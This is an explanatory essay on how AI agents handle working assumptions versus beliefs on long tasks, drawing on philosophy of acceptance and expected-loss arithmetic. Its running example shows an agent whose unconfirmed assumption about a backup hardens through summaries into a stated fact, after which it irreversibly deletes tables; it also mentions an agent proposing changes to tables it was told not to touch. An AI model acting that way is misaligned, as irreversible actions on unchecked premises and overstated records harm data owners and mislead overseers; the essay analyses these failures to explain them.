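# Working assumptions and beliefs in long tasks carried out by AI agents

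## What is the difference between assuming something and believing it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. On a long task it often has to plan on things it has not checked. Suppose a company gives an agent three days to move its customer database to a new system. The company backs up the old database every night, and on the first day the agent can see from the logs that the backup job finishes without errors. It cannot see which tables the job copies, and the database administrator, the only person who knows, is not answering messages. Rather than wait, the agent plans on the assumption that the nightly backup covers every table, so it starts the move without making its own copy. On the third day it is due to delete the old tables.

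The deletion on day three is fairly safe if the backup covers everything, as the agent assumed on day one, because someone can then restore the originals of any records damaged in the transfer. But if the backup skips a table and the transfer of that table also went wrong, the data are lost.

### Belief, credence and acceptance

In ordinary speech, one might say that the agent believed the backup covered every table, but "believed" can mean several things that philosophers distinguish.

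*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Beliefs need not be weighty or uncertain. People believe that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk. In the database case, the belief that the backup is complete should depend on evidence, such as the backup logs or a successful test restore. The Thursday deadline is not evidence, even if a complete backup would make it easier to meet. A belief also applies across situations. Someone who believes that the backup covers every table will take that to be true both when drawing up a schedule and when an auditor asks about it a month later.

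Belief comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. A bet is the usual way to determine that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a person who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed. That person should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. An agent that thought the backup was nine times more likely to have full coverage than a gap would have a credence of 0.9 that the coverage is full.

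Believing something may be different from having a high enough credence in it. The same encyclopedia entry describes the holder of a ticket in a fair lottery, who might have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the question as open. The same person may flatly believe that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is lower.

Acceptance means taking something for granted in reasoning and planning, for a purpose and in a context, whether or not one believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally consider acceptance more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular action. Someone who accepts a proposition decides to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled, though new evidence or a new risk can reopen it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued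 that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another. A working assumption is a proposition that an agent accepts in this way so that it can plan, without having established it.

In the database example, the agent's credence on the first evening that the backup covers everything is 0.9. But its plan must either include a step for copying the old tables somewhere safe or leave that step out. The agent has left it out, so it is treating full coverage as settled for the purposes of the plan. If a manager asked that evening whether the backup covers everything, the honest answer would be "probably, but I haven't been able to confirm it". That answer doesn't contradict the plan, because it reports the agent's credence, while the plan rests on an acceptance.

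The agent also doesn't have to accept the same assumption in every later decision. It could rely on the backup while copying data, a step it can repeat if something goes wrong, and still decline to rely on it when deleting. The evidence might be the same both times, but being wrong would do more harm when deleting.

(Whether a language model literally believes anything is a matter of dispute. The words are useful in the meantime for describing how a claim figures in an agent's work: what it would answer if someone asked about the claim, and what it builds on top of it.)

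### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by putting it inside a program that runs in a loop. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, includes code for a small agent. The program sends the model a task description and a list of tools. The model replies with text, often its reasoning about what to do next, and usually a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool or the program reaches its turn limit.

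*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, describes the same cycle more generally: the agent observes its surroundings, plans, acts, and updates its memory before observing again. In one pass of the database example, the agent might reason that it should know what the backup covers before it goes further, then ask for the backup log and receive one with a line for each night and no errors. On the next pass it messages the administrator, and on the one after that, finding no reply, it decides to carry on without one.

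Usually, the model does not change during a task. Training fixes its parameters beforehand, and nothing it reads on one turn changes them for the next. The conversation links the turns, because the program sends it again each time with a little more text at the end.

That conversation has to fit in the context window, the text that a model can read at one time, which serves as the agent's working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The models in He's guide have windows of a million tokens, up from 200,000 in earlier models. The guide's sample agent only had to read and compare eight review articles on organisms used in ageing research, from yeast to monkeys, but it had accumulated 335,279 tokens by its fifth turn. File contents made up about 96 percent of those tokens and the agent's own reasoning less than 2 percent, so a remark such as "I have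 not confirmed this" would have been a very small part of the text.

Models recall details less accurately as the text in their context window grows, even before the window is full. Developers call this context rot. A warning can remain in the window and still have no influence. Wang and colleagues describe a user who tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes dropping an index on those tables, although the instruction is still in its history.

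One remedy for a conversation that grows too long is compaction, in which the program has a model summarise the conversation so far and replaces the original with the summary. In He's trial, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything the agent had read and written. The guide describes the method as "lossy by design", and in a small test the summary kept three central facts from the articles but lost three obscure figures from their appendices.

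Some of the loss depends on implementation details that few users would look at. The guide illustrates compaction with a simplified version, about 25 lines of code, that passes the agent's own remarks to the summariser in full but cuts each tool result to its first 200 characters. The summariser would therefore get all of the agent's conclusion about the backup but only the beginning of the log behind it. Anthropic's full version differs in several respects, but by default it instructs the summariser to provide anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The default instruction does not include separating what the agent found out from what it assumed, but developers can replace it with one that does.

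A lighter remedy is to remove only the old tool results. The program replaces each one with a short placeholder and keeps the record that the agent used the tool. The migration agent could then still see that it had opened the backup log on day one, but it would have to open the log again to see what was in it.

The last piece is the memory store, which holds notes that the agent keeps outside the context window and reads back when it needs them, often in a later session. The model decides what to store, and creates, edits and deletes notes by calling a tool. In He's example, an agent that has worked out in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate in the laboratory can start the next session from that finding instead of rediscovering it. But the second session starts without the reasons for the finding unless the note includes them.

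### How an assumption can turn into a fact

An agent carries mostly text from one day to the next. A person who spent Monday failing to reach the administrator might still feel uneasy about it on Wednesday without having written anything down, but an agent has no such feeling to rely on once the relevant lines have left its context window. The difference between "assumed" and "found" survives if a record marks it. Otherwise, the agent or someone reviewing its work has to be able to work it out again, perhaps by reading a complete log of its actions and finding no check, or by inspecting the backup afresh.

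The agent's notes might change over the three days. On the first evening it writes, "Could not reach the administrator. Assuming for now that the nightly backup covers all tables; confirm before deleting anything." Overnight the conversation passes its limit, and the summary includes the line "Relying on nightly backup (covers all tables), no separate copy needed." By the third morning, a list of facts about the old system includes "backup covers all tables". Each version is a fair shortening of the one before it, but the list no longer includes the reminder to confirm or any sign that confirmation was needed. The agent reads the list, concludes that the condition for deletion is met, and goes ahead with the deletion.

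This is an example of hardening, in which an agent comes to treat a working assumption as an established fact without new evidence for it. The agent's credence on day one was 0.9, and nothing on day two gave it a reason to raise that number. An overseer (the person or system responsible for checking what the agent does and why) who opens the notes on day three sees the same confident line and has no more reason than the agent to question it.

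Hardening is different from making a bad assumption. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures of agents on long tasks into seven kinds, one of which is false assumptions. In one of their examples, an agent assumes that every table has a column called "created_at" and keeps writing queries that depend on it. That agent was wrong from the start, whereas the migration agent's assumption was sensible when it was made and came with the right warning. The migration agent's assumption may also turn out to be true, in which case the deletion does no harm and nobody learns that the agent was relying on luck. Another of Wang and colleagues' examples is closer to hardening: an agent issues a command that fails silently, treats that step as done, and runs further commands that depend on it.

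Shortening doesn't always remove the warning either. When the agent in He's trial compacted its history, it had read the second group of articles but had not yet written its note on them, and the summary recorded this in capital letters. So a summary can preserve the status of a piece of work as well as its content. But an unverified premise is easier to leave out than an unfinished step, because the agent must return to the step but can continue the work without returning to the premise.

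### How long agents work unattended

The more often an agent compresses its history or restarts from its notes, the more likely it is to lose a warning. A job could now plausibly last three days. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written over 11 days, working "largely autonomously". Dozens of agents shared the work, and a researcher gave them occasional high-level instructions. This case is far from typical. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI complete a little under half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

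Several early attempts at the proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful attempt used a platform that mapped the theorem statements and the links between them, and the agents consulted this map to decide what to prove next. The proof-checking program, Lean, also checks every step, and Anthropic could confirm that the finished proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. That check would have revealed any assumption the agents had forgotten to prove. The migration agent has no comparable check on its reasons, because the database will run a command to delete a table whether or not the backup contains a copy.

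## What do philosophers mean by acceptance, and does it differ from belief?

On the first evening of the migration, the agent wrote that it was "assuming for now" that the nightly backup covers all tables. Philosophers disagree about what it means to assume something in this way. Some treat assuming as one of a large family of attitudes that also includes belief. Others describe it as choosing premises, which a person can do regardless of what they believe. Sceptics argue that ordinary beliefs and goals already explain all the cases, so the word "acceptance" names nothing new. If they are right, a full list of an agent's goals and credences would already account for its working assumptions.

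### Three accounts of acceptance

Robert Stalnaker introduced "acceptance" as a technical term in *Inquiry* (1984). He applied it to belief and to attitudes such as presuming, postulating, assuming and supposing. Stalnaker says that to accept a proposition is to treat it as true in one way or another and to ignore, "for the moment at least, the possibility that it is false" (quoted in Paglieri, *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*). The migration agent accepts in this sense that the backup is complete. A more careful agent that had restored the backup and counted the tables would accept this too, so Stalnaker's term doesn't distinguish the agent that checked from the one that didn't.

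Stalnaker's definition also implies that people accept everything they believe. Bratman's ladder example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts against this. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but refuse to take that for granted until they have tested it, because a lot depends on it and testing ladders is a good general policy. If this person believes the ladder is stable without accepting that it is, then belief is not a kind of acceptance, and a person can have either one without the other.

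L. Jonathan Cohen explicitly separated acceptance from belief, first in a 1989 article and then in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one thinks about it. He defined acceptance as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so (quoted in Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*). A person who accepts a proposition uses it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true to them. One of Cohen's examples is an attorney who believes that a client is guilty but reasons from the premise that the client is innocent when pleading before the jury.

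People can't choose their beliefs in the way they can choose their policies. In *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, Engel (1998) remarks that he could not believe at will that his trousers are on fire, even for a large amount of money. He could still accept it for ten minutes, perhaps for a fire drill. A person also either has a policy or doesn't. The attorney might be 80 percent sure that the client is guilty, but nobody uses a client's innocence as a premise to degree 0.2. According to Engel, Cohen did allow that a proposition can be more or less worthy of acceptance.

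On Cohen's account of acceptance, a person who accepts some premises also accepts whatever they can see follows from them. Belief doesn't work this way if it only requires a high enough credence. In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén considers someone who believes any proposition in which their credence is above 0.9, and who has a credence of 0.94 in each of two independent propositions. Their credence that both are true should be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, so they believe each proposition but not the two together, even though there is nothing wrong with their credences.

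Dellsén concludes that the demand to be consistent, and to follow premises through to their consequences, applies to what a person treats as given while trying to understand something, not to what the person believes. An explanation would be strange if it relied on two premises that no one was allowed to combine.

Plans resemble explanations in this respect. An agent can't assume that the backup is complete, assume separately that the transfer script handles dates correctly, and then refuse to assume both when it draws up a schedule. This lets the agent reason without stopping at each doubt, but the doubts add up unnoticed. If a plan depends on seven independent assumptions, each with a credence of 0.9, the credence that all seven hold is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48, so it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is false.

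Bratman emphasized that acceptance depends on context. People accept things for one purpose and not for another, but belief does not vary in this way. In Engel's example, it would be absurd to believe on Wednesdays but not on Sundays that Hong Kong is a noisy town, unless the evidence differed between the two days. Bratman also denied that accepting is merely supposing or pretending. To suppose something is to entertain it for the sake of argument. The migration agent might suppose that the backup skips the customer table, work out which records would then be at risk, and drop the supposition without having acted on it. When the same agent accepts that the backup is complete, it acts on this by leaving a step out of its actual plan.

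Cohen and Bratman also differ over how much counts as acceptance. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, explains that for Cohen, people accept whatever they use as a premise in practical reasoning, including what they believe. For Bratman, belief is the default background of all reasoning, and acceptance is an adjustment to it. Soter prefers Bratman's version, arguing that nothing further needs explaining when people simply act on what they believe. Bratman's version would also make an agent's premises easier to track, since one would only have to mark where the plan departs from what the agent believes.

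Alston uses the word more narrowly than Cohen or Bratman. For him, to accept something is to regard it as true, and a person can adopt a working hypothesis without doing that. He imagines the captain of a defensive team in American football who has to guess the opposing quarterback's next play. The captain may conclude that the quarterback will send the fullback into the middle of the line, and so accept it. Or he may line up his players on that assumption without taking a stand on whether it is true. By Cohen's and Bratman's definitions, the migration agent accepts that the backup is complete, but by Alston's it only assumes so.

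Alston's narrower usage helps locate what goes wrong in the agent's notes. He lists six tendencies that go with believing something: to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so, to believe what follows from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to act accordingly. Accepting something brings all of these except the feeling. On the first evening, the agent's honest answer to whether the backup covers everything was "probably, but I haven't been able to confirm it", which is how someone who is only assuming would answer. On the third morning, its list of facts supports a plain yes. By then the assumption has hardened, and the agent has gone from assuming to accepting in Alston's sense, whether or not it has anything that deserves to be called belief.

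Philosophers of science also use "acceptance" in a sense that comes from Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). A scientist who accepts a theory in this sense believes what it says about observable things but need not believe in the unobservable things it describes. The scientist also commits to using the theory's concepts to deal with future observations, and van Fraassen notes that a commitment is neither true nor false.

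### Bratman's five pressures

Bratman argues that acceptance differs from belief, using examples in which people sensibly reason from something other than their best estimate. He sorts the examples by the practical pressure involved. People accept things to keep their reasoning simple, because one kind of error would be worse than another, because they have to cooperate, because they have a special relationship with someone, or because they could not plan at all otherwise.

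His example of unequal costs is a person planning a major construction project, who has to decide now whether to do it all at once or in two parts. Each subcontractor can give only a range of possible costs. The planner takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and works out on that basis whether there is enough money for the whole project. The planner would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual total, with the closest guess winning.

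In the example of a special relation, a close friend is accused of a terrible crime. The evidence against him is strong, but he insists he is innocent. Someone planning a dinner party might take his innocence for granted out of loyalty and invite him. If the same person were on the jury, they should not take his innocence for granted out of friendship.

Bratman illustrates the preconditions of planning with a soldier in a war zone who doubts that he will live through the day and says so in a letter that morning. When the soldier then plans his tour of the battlefield, he takes it for granted that he will be there to carry it out, because he could not begin planning otherwise.

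The need for simplicity can lead someone to accept a claim, as in an example of Engel's. He thinks it will probably rain, and he dislikes both carrying an umbrella and getting wet. Instead of weighing all this up, he takes it for granted that it will rain and brings the umbrella. Bratman conceded that such cases don't settle whether acceptance differs from belief, so the argument depends on the other four pressures. Cooperation produces acceptance because people who work together need common premises, including some that individual members privately doubt.

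An AI agent on a long task faces most of these pressures. It has limited time and a limited context window, and each possibility it keeps open requires more text and further checks. It may have to cooperate with others. For example, an agent writing an import script has to take for granted the table layout that another agent is designing. It also can't plan without some premises, such as that its tools will still work tomorrow and that the program will start it again. The pressure from special relations is the weakest, since an agent has no old friends. The nearest equivalent is probably an instruction to give someone the benefit of the doubt, as when a shop tells its customer-service agent to take a customer's word that a parcel never arrived.

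When one error would be worse than the other, both the builder and the migration agent should plan for the worse case. The builder accepts something unfavourable and rather unlikely, because running out of money halfway would be worse than splitting the project needlessly. That working assumption leaves a margin for being wrong. The migration agent's working assumption, that the backup was complete, is favourable and likely but leaves no such margin. The agent adopted it because the administrator wasn't answering and the work had to start. If the consequences of error had governed its plan for the deletion, it would have assumed the backup was incomplete and made its own copy.

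### Relying on one's own future actions

Some premises in a plan are about what the planner will do later. Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, gives the example of someone who intends to spend a weekend in Chicago. This person can plan to see a basketball game on Saturday and have lunch with an old friend on Sunday, and the friend can plan on the lunch too. In making these plans, both take it for granted that the person will be in Chicago.

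The philosopher J. David Velleman concludes that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. He asks why anyone should plan on my being in Chicago if I don't know whether I will be there. Bratman disagrees. He points out that someone attempting a difficult rescue can be fully determined to succeed and yet have no belief either way about whether they will.

Alfred Mele, who also holds that intention doesn't require this belief, had anticipated such an objection. He denied that intentions need beliefs about success to coordinate what people do. In his example, a basketball player, Dumars, goes to the foul line with his team four points behind and three seconds left. The team has a plan for this situation, and Dumars intends to play his part, although he thinks the plan will probably fail. His intention can still help him coordinate with his teammates, and on the way to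 the line he can even form a further intention to explain the strategy in an interview after the game. Alonso finds serious difficulties in this answer. One weakness is that the interview doesn't depend on the strategy working, whereas the Sunday lunch can't go ahead unless the traveller is in Chicago.

Alonso's own answer is that the planner relies on the future action. In *What is reliance?*, Alonso (2014) says that reliance aims to guide thought and action in a way that makes sense given one's ends. People therefore typically adopt and revise it for practical reasons, which isn't typical of belief. The traveller who books a restaurant relies on being in Chicago, and doesn't also need to believe that they will be there.

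The same substitution affects an argument that intention always involves belief. The argument starts from a widely held rule that people can intend only what they take to be up to them, which is why nobody can intend to win the lottery. In the usual version, a person who intends to do something must believe that they will do it if they intend to. If people also know what they intend, then anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, changes the rule to require reliance instead of belief, so the argument no longer shows that the person believes they will act.

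The migration agent's working assumption about the backup rested on another assumption, about what the agent itself would do on the third day. Its note on the first evening ended with "confirm before deleting anything", and leaving out the separate copy was sensible partly because the agent was going to confirm before it did anything irreversible. People can usually count on their intentions to last until it is time to act, at least for important things. But the agent's intention was a few words in a file, and once a summary left them out, the agent was no longer going to make the check its plan depended on.

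### Can beliefs and goals explain the same cases?

Paglieri agrees that the people in Bratman's examples behave sensibly, but he argues that belief and desire are enough to explain their behaviour. The builder thinks costs are unlikely to reach the top of the range, but he believes that they could and that this would cause financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. Those beliefs and goals make the cautious budget reasonable. Paglieri finds it more natural to say that the builder doesn't want to risk very high costs than to say that he accepts that they will occur.

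Paglieri treats the other examples in the same way. The host and the juror may have the same beliefs about the accused friend, but the host wants to be loyal and the juror wants to reach the truth. The soldier is convinced that giving in to despair would keep him from doing his duty, and he is determined to avoid that disgrace. A soldier without that sense of duty, he adds, might reasonably stay in a trench and make no plans. "Acceptance" would then be at most a shorthand for certain combinations of beliefs and goals, and a poor one, since nobody has said precisely which combinations it covers.

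Some defenders of credences go further than Paglieri and hold that flat belief is also irrelevant to rational action. On this view, how probable a person thinks the outcomes are and how much they want them are enough to determine what they should do. Engel does not go that far, but he argues that the builder's acceptance also depends on credences. Following D. S. Clarke, Engel says that the builder really accepts a claim about how probable a certain total is, which the builder reaches from his own estimates.

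We can test the objection with the builder's arithmetic. Suppose each of five subcontractors independently has a one in ten chance of charging the top of the range. The chance that all five do so is one in 100,000, so the builder's total, which assumes they all will, is far above his estimate of the cost. Nor does the total follow from his belief that costs could be high and his desire to avoid ruin, because someone with the same beliefs and the same fear might instead add 15 percent to the expected cost. The builder has settled on one set of figures and is calculating with them.

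Paglieri could reply that the builder also believes this is a sound rule for budgeting. The builder may well believe that, but the belief explains why he chose the figures and doesn't explain what he is doing when he reasons from them. A full description must include his decision to use these figures as premises for this purpose, which is very close to what Cohen meant by a policy of acceptance.

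The soldier is a better case for Paglieri, though for a reason Paglieri doesn't give. A sense of duty explains why the soldier makes a plan at all, but the plan still seems to need the premise that he will be alive in the afternoon. He could avoid that premise by planning to inspect the eastern post if he is alive at noon. This conditional plan works just as well, because he won't need a plan if he is dead. So he can plan his whole day while doubting that he will survive, without ever taking his survival for granted.

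That solution works only when the other possibility needs no preparation. The soldier's commander has to decide who will inspect the post if the soldier is killed. The migration agent is in a similar position to the commander. If the backup has a gap, somebody will need a copy of the old tables, and that copy has to be made before the deletion. An agent that leaves this possibility out of its plan has done something that its credence of 0.9 doesn't describe, since another agent with the same credence and goals could have planned for it.

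However, a planner can't include every branch in a plan, and this is the best reply to Paglieri. Ten open yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and twenty have more than a million. Engel reports the argument that people who tried to reason with exact degrees of belief throughout would face computations that grow in this way. Bratman argues that when agents have seriously limited resources and need to coordinate their own actions over time, their existing plans filter their options, so they need to consider only those that fit what they have already decided. This filtering requires premises that stay fixed while the agent is using them.

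In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim asks how people decide which possibilities matter to a decision. He argues that for each decision, people construct the beliefs they deliberate with, and that these are distinct from a stable set of background attitudes. Kim calls both kinds of attitude beliefs, which Bratman would not, but he agrees with Bratman that the premises of a particular decision can differ from a person's standing opinions.

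These fixed premises also have their own rules for when to adopt and drop them. A deadline can be a good reason to start relying on the backup, and an approaching irreversible step can be a good reason to stop, though neither is evidence about whether the backup is complete. Once the builder has decided about the project, he can forget his worst-case total, but he will still have an opinion about what plumbers charge. None of this requires acceptance to be a basic mental state, and Paglieri may be right that every acceptance is made up of beliefs and goals. But someone who knew only the agent's credences and general goals still couldn't tell which propositions it was currently relying on, or when it should stop relying on them.

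Paglieri rejects Bratman's version of acceptance but proposes his own. On his account, believing something means being ready to act on it whatever the circumstances, while accepting it means being ready to act on it only if one believes that some further condition holds. The host accepts something like "if a dear friend is in legal trouble and I am planning a social event, I won't shut him out". The host accepts this in every context, including the courtroom, where the condition isn't met, and the context affects only when he acts on it.

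Following the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, Paglieri treats acceptance of a conditional as a disposition to form one belief on acquiring another, and he extends the idea to action. He denies that this attitude is just belief in an "if" sentence, because of a result in probability theory. The usual test for whether to accept "if A, then B" is to add A hypothetically to one's beliefs and see how likely B then looks, which gives the conditional probability of B given A. David Lewis proved that, apart from trivial cases, the probability of a conditional statement can't always equal this conditional probability. So how acceptable a conditional is can't simply be one's credence in a conditional statement.

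His proposal fits the migration agent's notes rather well. The note from the first evening contains both an assumption and a condition: the agent will rely on the backup as long as it is not deleting anything. The list from the third morning contains only the assumption. Paglieri says that a person who endorses a proposition without conditions believes it. By his definition, an agent that loses the condition and keeps using the proposition has moved from accepting it to believing it, or at least to acting exactly as a believer would.

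### Can acceptance turn into belief?

People can also go from accepting something to believing it without losing any notes. Alston describes Christians who doubt the central doctrines but decide to build their lives on them. He thinks their acceptance can turn into belief as they become more involved in the religion. He offers this only as a possibility, and says he has no statistics even on how many Christians accept the doctrines without firmly believing them.

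Accepting a proposition can plausibly lead people to believe it by affecting the evidence they later encounter. Alston notes that people can influence their beliefs indirectly, for instance by exposing themselves selectively to considerations on one side. Acceptance can have this effect without anyone intending it, because someone who accepts a proposition has stopped inquiring into it and mostly encounters whatever their plan happens to put in front of them. The migration agent sees three days of tables being copied without incident. That can easily seem to support the plan, although it has no bearing on what the backup contains.

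Soter describes the opposite tendency. In Soter's account, accepting something one doesn't believe means continually blocking the belief's usual effects on thought and action, and then redirecting one's reasoning towards what one has accepted. A parent who thinks his child is lying but decides to take the child's word has to notice and stop the suspicion each time it would guide him. This takes continuing effort, so he is likely to fall back on what he believes when he is tired or distracted. Soter's evidence is indirect, since it comes from psychological research on how people control their emotional responses, but the prediction is familiar from ordinary life.

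The parent remains suspicious despite his acceptance, and he returns to his doubts when his attention lapses. The migration agent kept its doubts only in its text, so if it loses that text, it is left with the assumption but not the doubts.

Cohen analysed self-deception as believing one thing while accepting its opposite. For example, a person who believes on good evidence that he is ill might accept that he is well. Engel thinks this analysis is correct for at least some cases, because it explains how the person avoids holding two contradictory beliefs. He still considers the self-deceiver irrational, because he thinks that what people accept should have some connection with what they believe.

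### When is acceptance reasonable?

If acceptance ought to have some connection with belief, perhaps only the belief needs assessing. Engel shows how strong the connection usually is. In his example, he takes his umbrella because he already thinks rain is likely. Taking it on a sunny day when every forecast predicts dry weather would be odd and to some extent irrational. He also mentions the story that Schopenhauer always insisted on sitting near the door in case of fire, which might have been prudent but looks more like a mania. Alston also sets limits on what people can accept. The football captain in his example could not accept that the quarterback will run the ball in the wrong direction.

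Engel borrows an example from Kant in which a physician must treat a patient who is in danger from an unknown disease. The physician looks at the symptoms, diagnoses consumption and treats the patient for it, while recognising that another doctor might make a more accurate diagnosis. The decision to act on this diagnosis could be reasonable even if the diagnosis is wrong, because waiting for certainty would also have put the patient at risk. Whether the physician read the symptoms well is therefore a separate question from whether he was right to begin treatment on that reading, and the two can have different answers.

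Both questions apply to the migration agent. Its credence of 0.9 was a fair response to clean logs and a silent administrator, but relying on the backup was reasonable for the copying but not for the deletion. How high a credence has to be before a given step depends on how much time and effort checking would take and what an error would destroy. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's credence would see 0.9 at both steps and miss the mistake.

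The table below puts belief and acceptance, largely as Engel contrasts them, beside supposition.

| | Belief | Acceptance | Supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | People can't believe at will | A choice, within limits that the evidence sets | A choice, with hardly any limits |
| **Response to evidence** | Should follow the evidence | Evidence counts, and so do costs, deadlines and purposes | Needs no evidence; people can suppose what they know to be false |
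| **Context** | The same in every context | Holds for a purpose and can lapse with it | Lasts as long as the argument |
| **Degree** | Comes in degrees | All or nothing | All or nothing |

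## When is it reasonable to plan on an assumption, and when should it be checked?

The migration agent was equally confident in the backup when it copied the tables and when it was about to delete them, but a mistake would do far more damage at the deletion. A planner that handled probabilities perfectly would weigh the possible damage at each step and never need to assume anything.

### Planning on credences alone

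AI researchers often describe such a planner with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, the chance of each observation in each state, and a number for how good or bad each outcome is. Because the planner can't tell which state it is in, it keeps a *belief state*, which despite its name consists of credences, with a probability for each possible state.

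In the simplest version of the database case, the backup either is complete, with probability 0.9, or has a gap, with probability 0.1. After each observation, the agent multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of seeing that observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent notices that the backup file is oddly small. It estimates that this would happen 30 percent of the time with a complete backup, because of compression, and 80 percent of the time with a gap. The products are 0.27 and 0.08, so the probability that the backup is complete falls to 0.27 / 0.35, or about 0.77.

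The planner then picks the action with the best expected result, taking into account what it might learn and do later. Checking the backup is one of the possible actions. It uses time or other resources, but it may improve later choices. Such a planner can't start treating an assumption as certain, because it always keeps the 0.1 in its calculations.

There are too many combinations for a planner to consider them all. If each of forty tables may or may not be in the backup, there are more than a trillion possible states. If the planner also looks ten steps ahead, with five possible actions at each step and two possible results for each action, those steps could go ten billion ways. So real planners have to assume some things are true, and they need a way to decide which assumptions to make and how long to keep them.

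### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a check

A small part of the ideal calculation is easy enough to do by hand. If the agent goes ahead without checking, its expected loss is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by what being wrong would cost. If it checks, it pays for the check and avoids that loss. So it should check when

(1 − credence) × loss if wrong > cost of checking.

Suppose the agent can check the backup in half an hour by restoring it to a spare machine and counting the tables. A mistake on day one would mean two hours of rework, while on day three, after the deletion, it would mean 40 hours rebuilding lost records.

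| | Day one (copying) | Day three (deleting) |
|---|---|---|
| **Credence that the backup is complete** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Loss if wrong** | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| **Expected loss without a check** | 0.2 hours | 4 hours |
| **Cost of checking** | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| **What to do** | Proceed | Check |
| **Credence at which a check stops being worthwhile** | 0.75 | 0.9875 |

The right policy differs between the two days even though the evidence is the same. An agent whose assumption has hardened into a fact won't recalculate the expected loss, and recalculating wouldn't help. Its credence is now effectively 1, so it would get an expected loss of zero whether the possible loss were 40 hours or 4,000. Even a smaller drift can do damage. If the agent's credence had risen from 0.9 to 0.99 without new evidence, it would calculate an expected loss of 0.4 hours on day three and skip the check.

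Among other simplifications, the rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer. Suppose the test restore misses one gap in five. It then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 40, or 3.2 hours on average, still far more than the time it takes. If it finds no gap, the credence rises to about 0.98, and a second check of the same quality would still save about 0.7 hours on average, provided it was independent of the first. Running the identical test again would probably miss the same gap.

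The rule also leaves out the time needed to fix any problem the check finds. If copying the old tables takes three hours, a one in ten chance of having to do so after the check adds 0.3 hours to the expected time. Checking is still by far the best choice. But if the agent can't check, perhaps because it lacks permission to restore the backup, it should spend the three hours on a copy, since going ahead without one has an expected loss of four hours.

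The rule also simplifies by treating each decision separately. An agent that knows it will delete the tables on day three will need the check anyway. Checking on day one takes 0.5 hours, while waiting adds 0.2 hours of expected rework, so the agent would do better to check at once. Waiting makes sense if the check might become unnecessary. If there is an even chance that the administrator will have answered by day three, waiting takes an expected 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 hours, slightly less than checking immediately. Proceeding on day one can therefore be sensible, but only if the agent will still know on day three that the assumption is unchecked.

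### Does belief depend on the stakes?

Some philosophers define belief using thresholds like the two in the last row of the table. In their view, an agent believes something when its credence in it is high enough, and the credence required rises with the stakes. The migration agent, with a credence of 0.9, would believe on day one that the backup was complete and stop believing it on day three, although it had learned nothing in between.

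In *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, Clarke defends the related view that a person believes something in a context when they have ruled out every possibility they take seriously in that context in which it is false. He quotes an example from Robert Nozick, who readily lists a new colleague among the people in his building who would never harm a child. When Nozick needs someone to look after his own child for two weeks, he starts to consider how likely he is to be wrong. Clarke argues that such a change doesn't require higher stakes, since mentioning a possibility can be enough to make others take it seriously.

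On Bratman's account, by contrast, people's beliefs stay the same and what they accept changes. On either account, the migration agent's note "backup covers all tables" is incomplete, because it leaves out the purpose for which the agent stopped considering that the backup might miss some tables.

Clarke's argument begins with sincere assertion, and it suggests one way a note can lose this information. What an assertion rules out depends on what the people in the conversation already take for granted. For example, everyone at a status meeting might presume that the backup job copies every table, so that the only open question is whether last night's run finished. The agent sincerely reports that the backup is complete, which in that conversation rules out only a failed run. Copied into a list of facts about the old system, the same words look like a claim that the backup includes every table,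 which nobody at the meeting had asked about.

### When there is no exact credence

So far the agent has had a credence of exactly 0.9, but clean logs and a silent administrator don't justify that precision. A range such as 0.8 to 0.99, which philosophers call an imprecise credence, might be more accurate. On day one the expected loss is between 0.02 and 0.4 hours, so the agent should proceed without the half-hour check whichever figure it uses. On day three the expected loss is between 0.4 and 8 hours, so the agent should make the check unless its credence is at the top of the range, above 0.9875.

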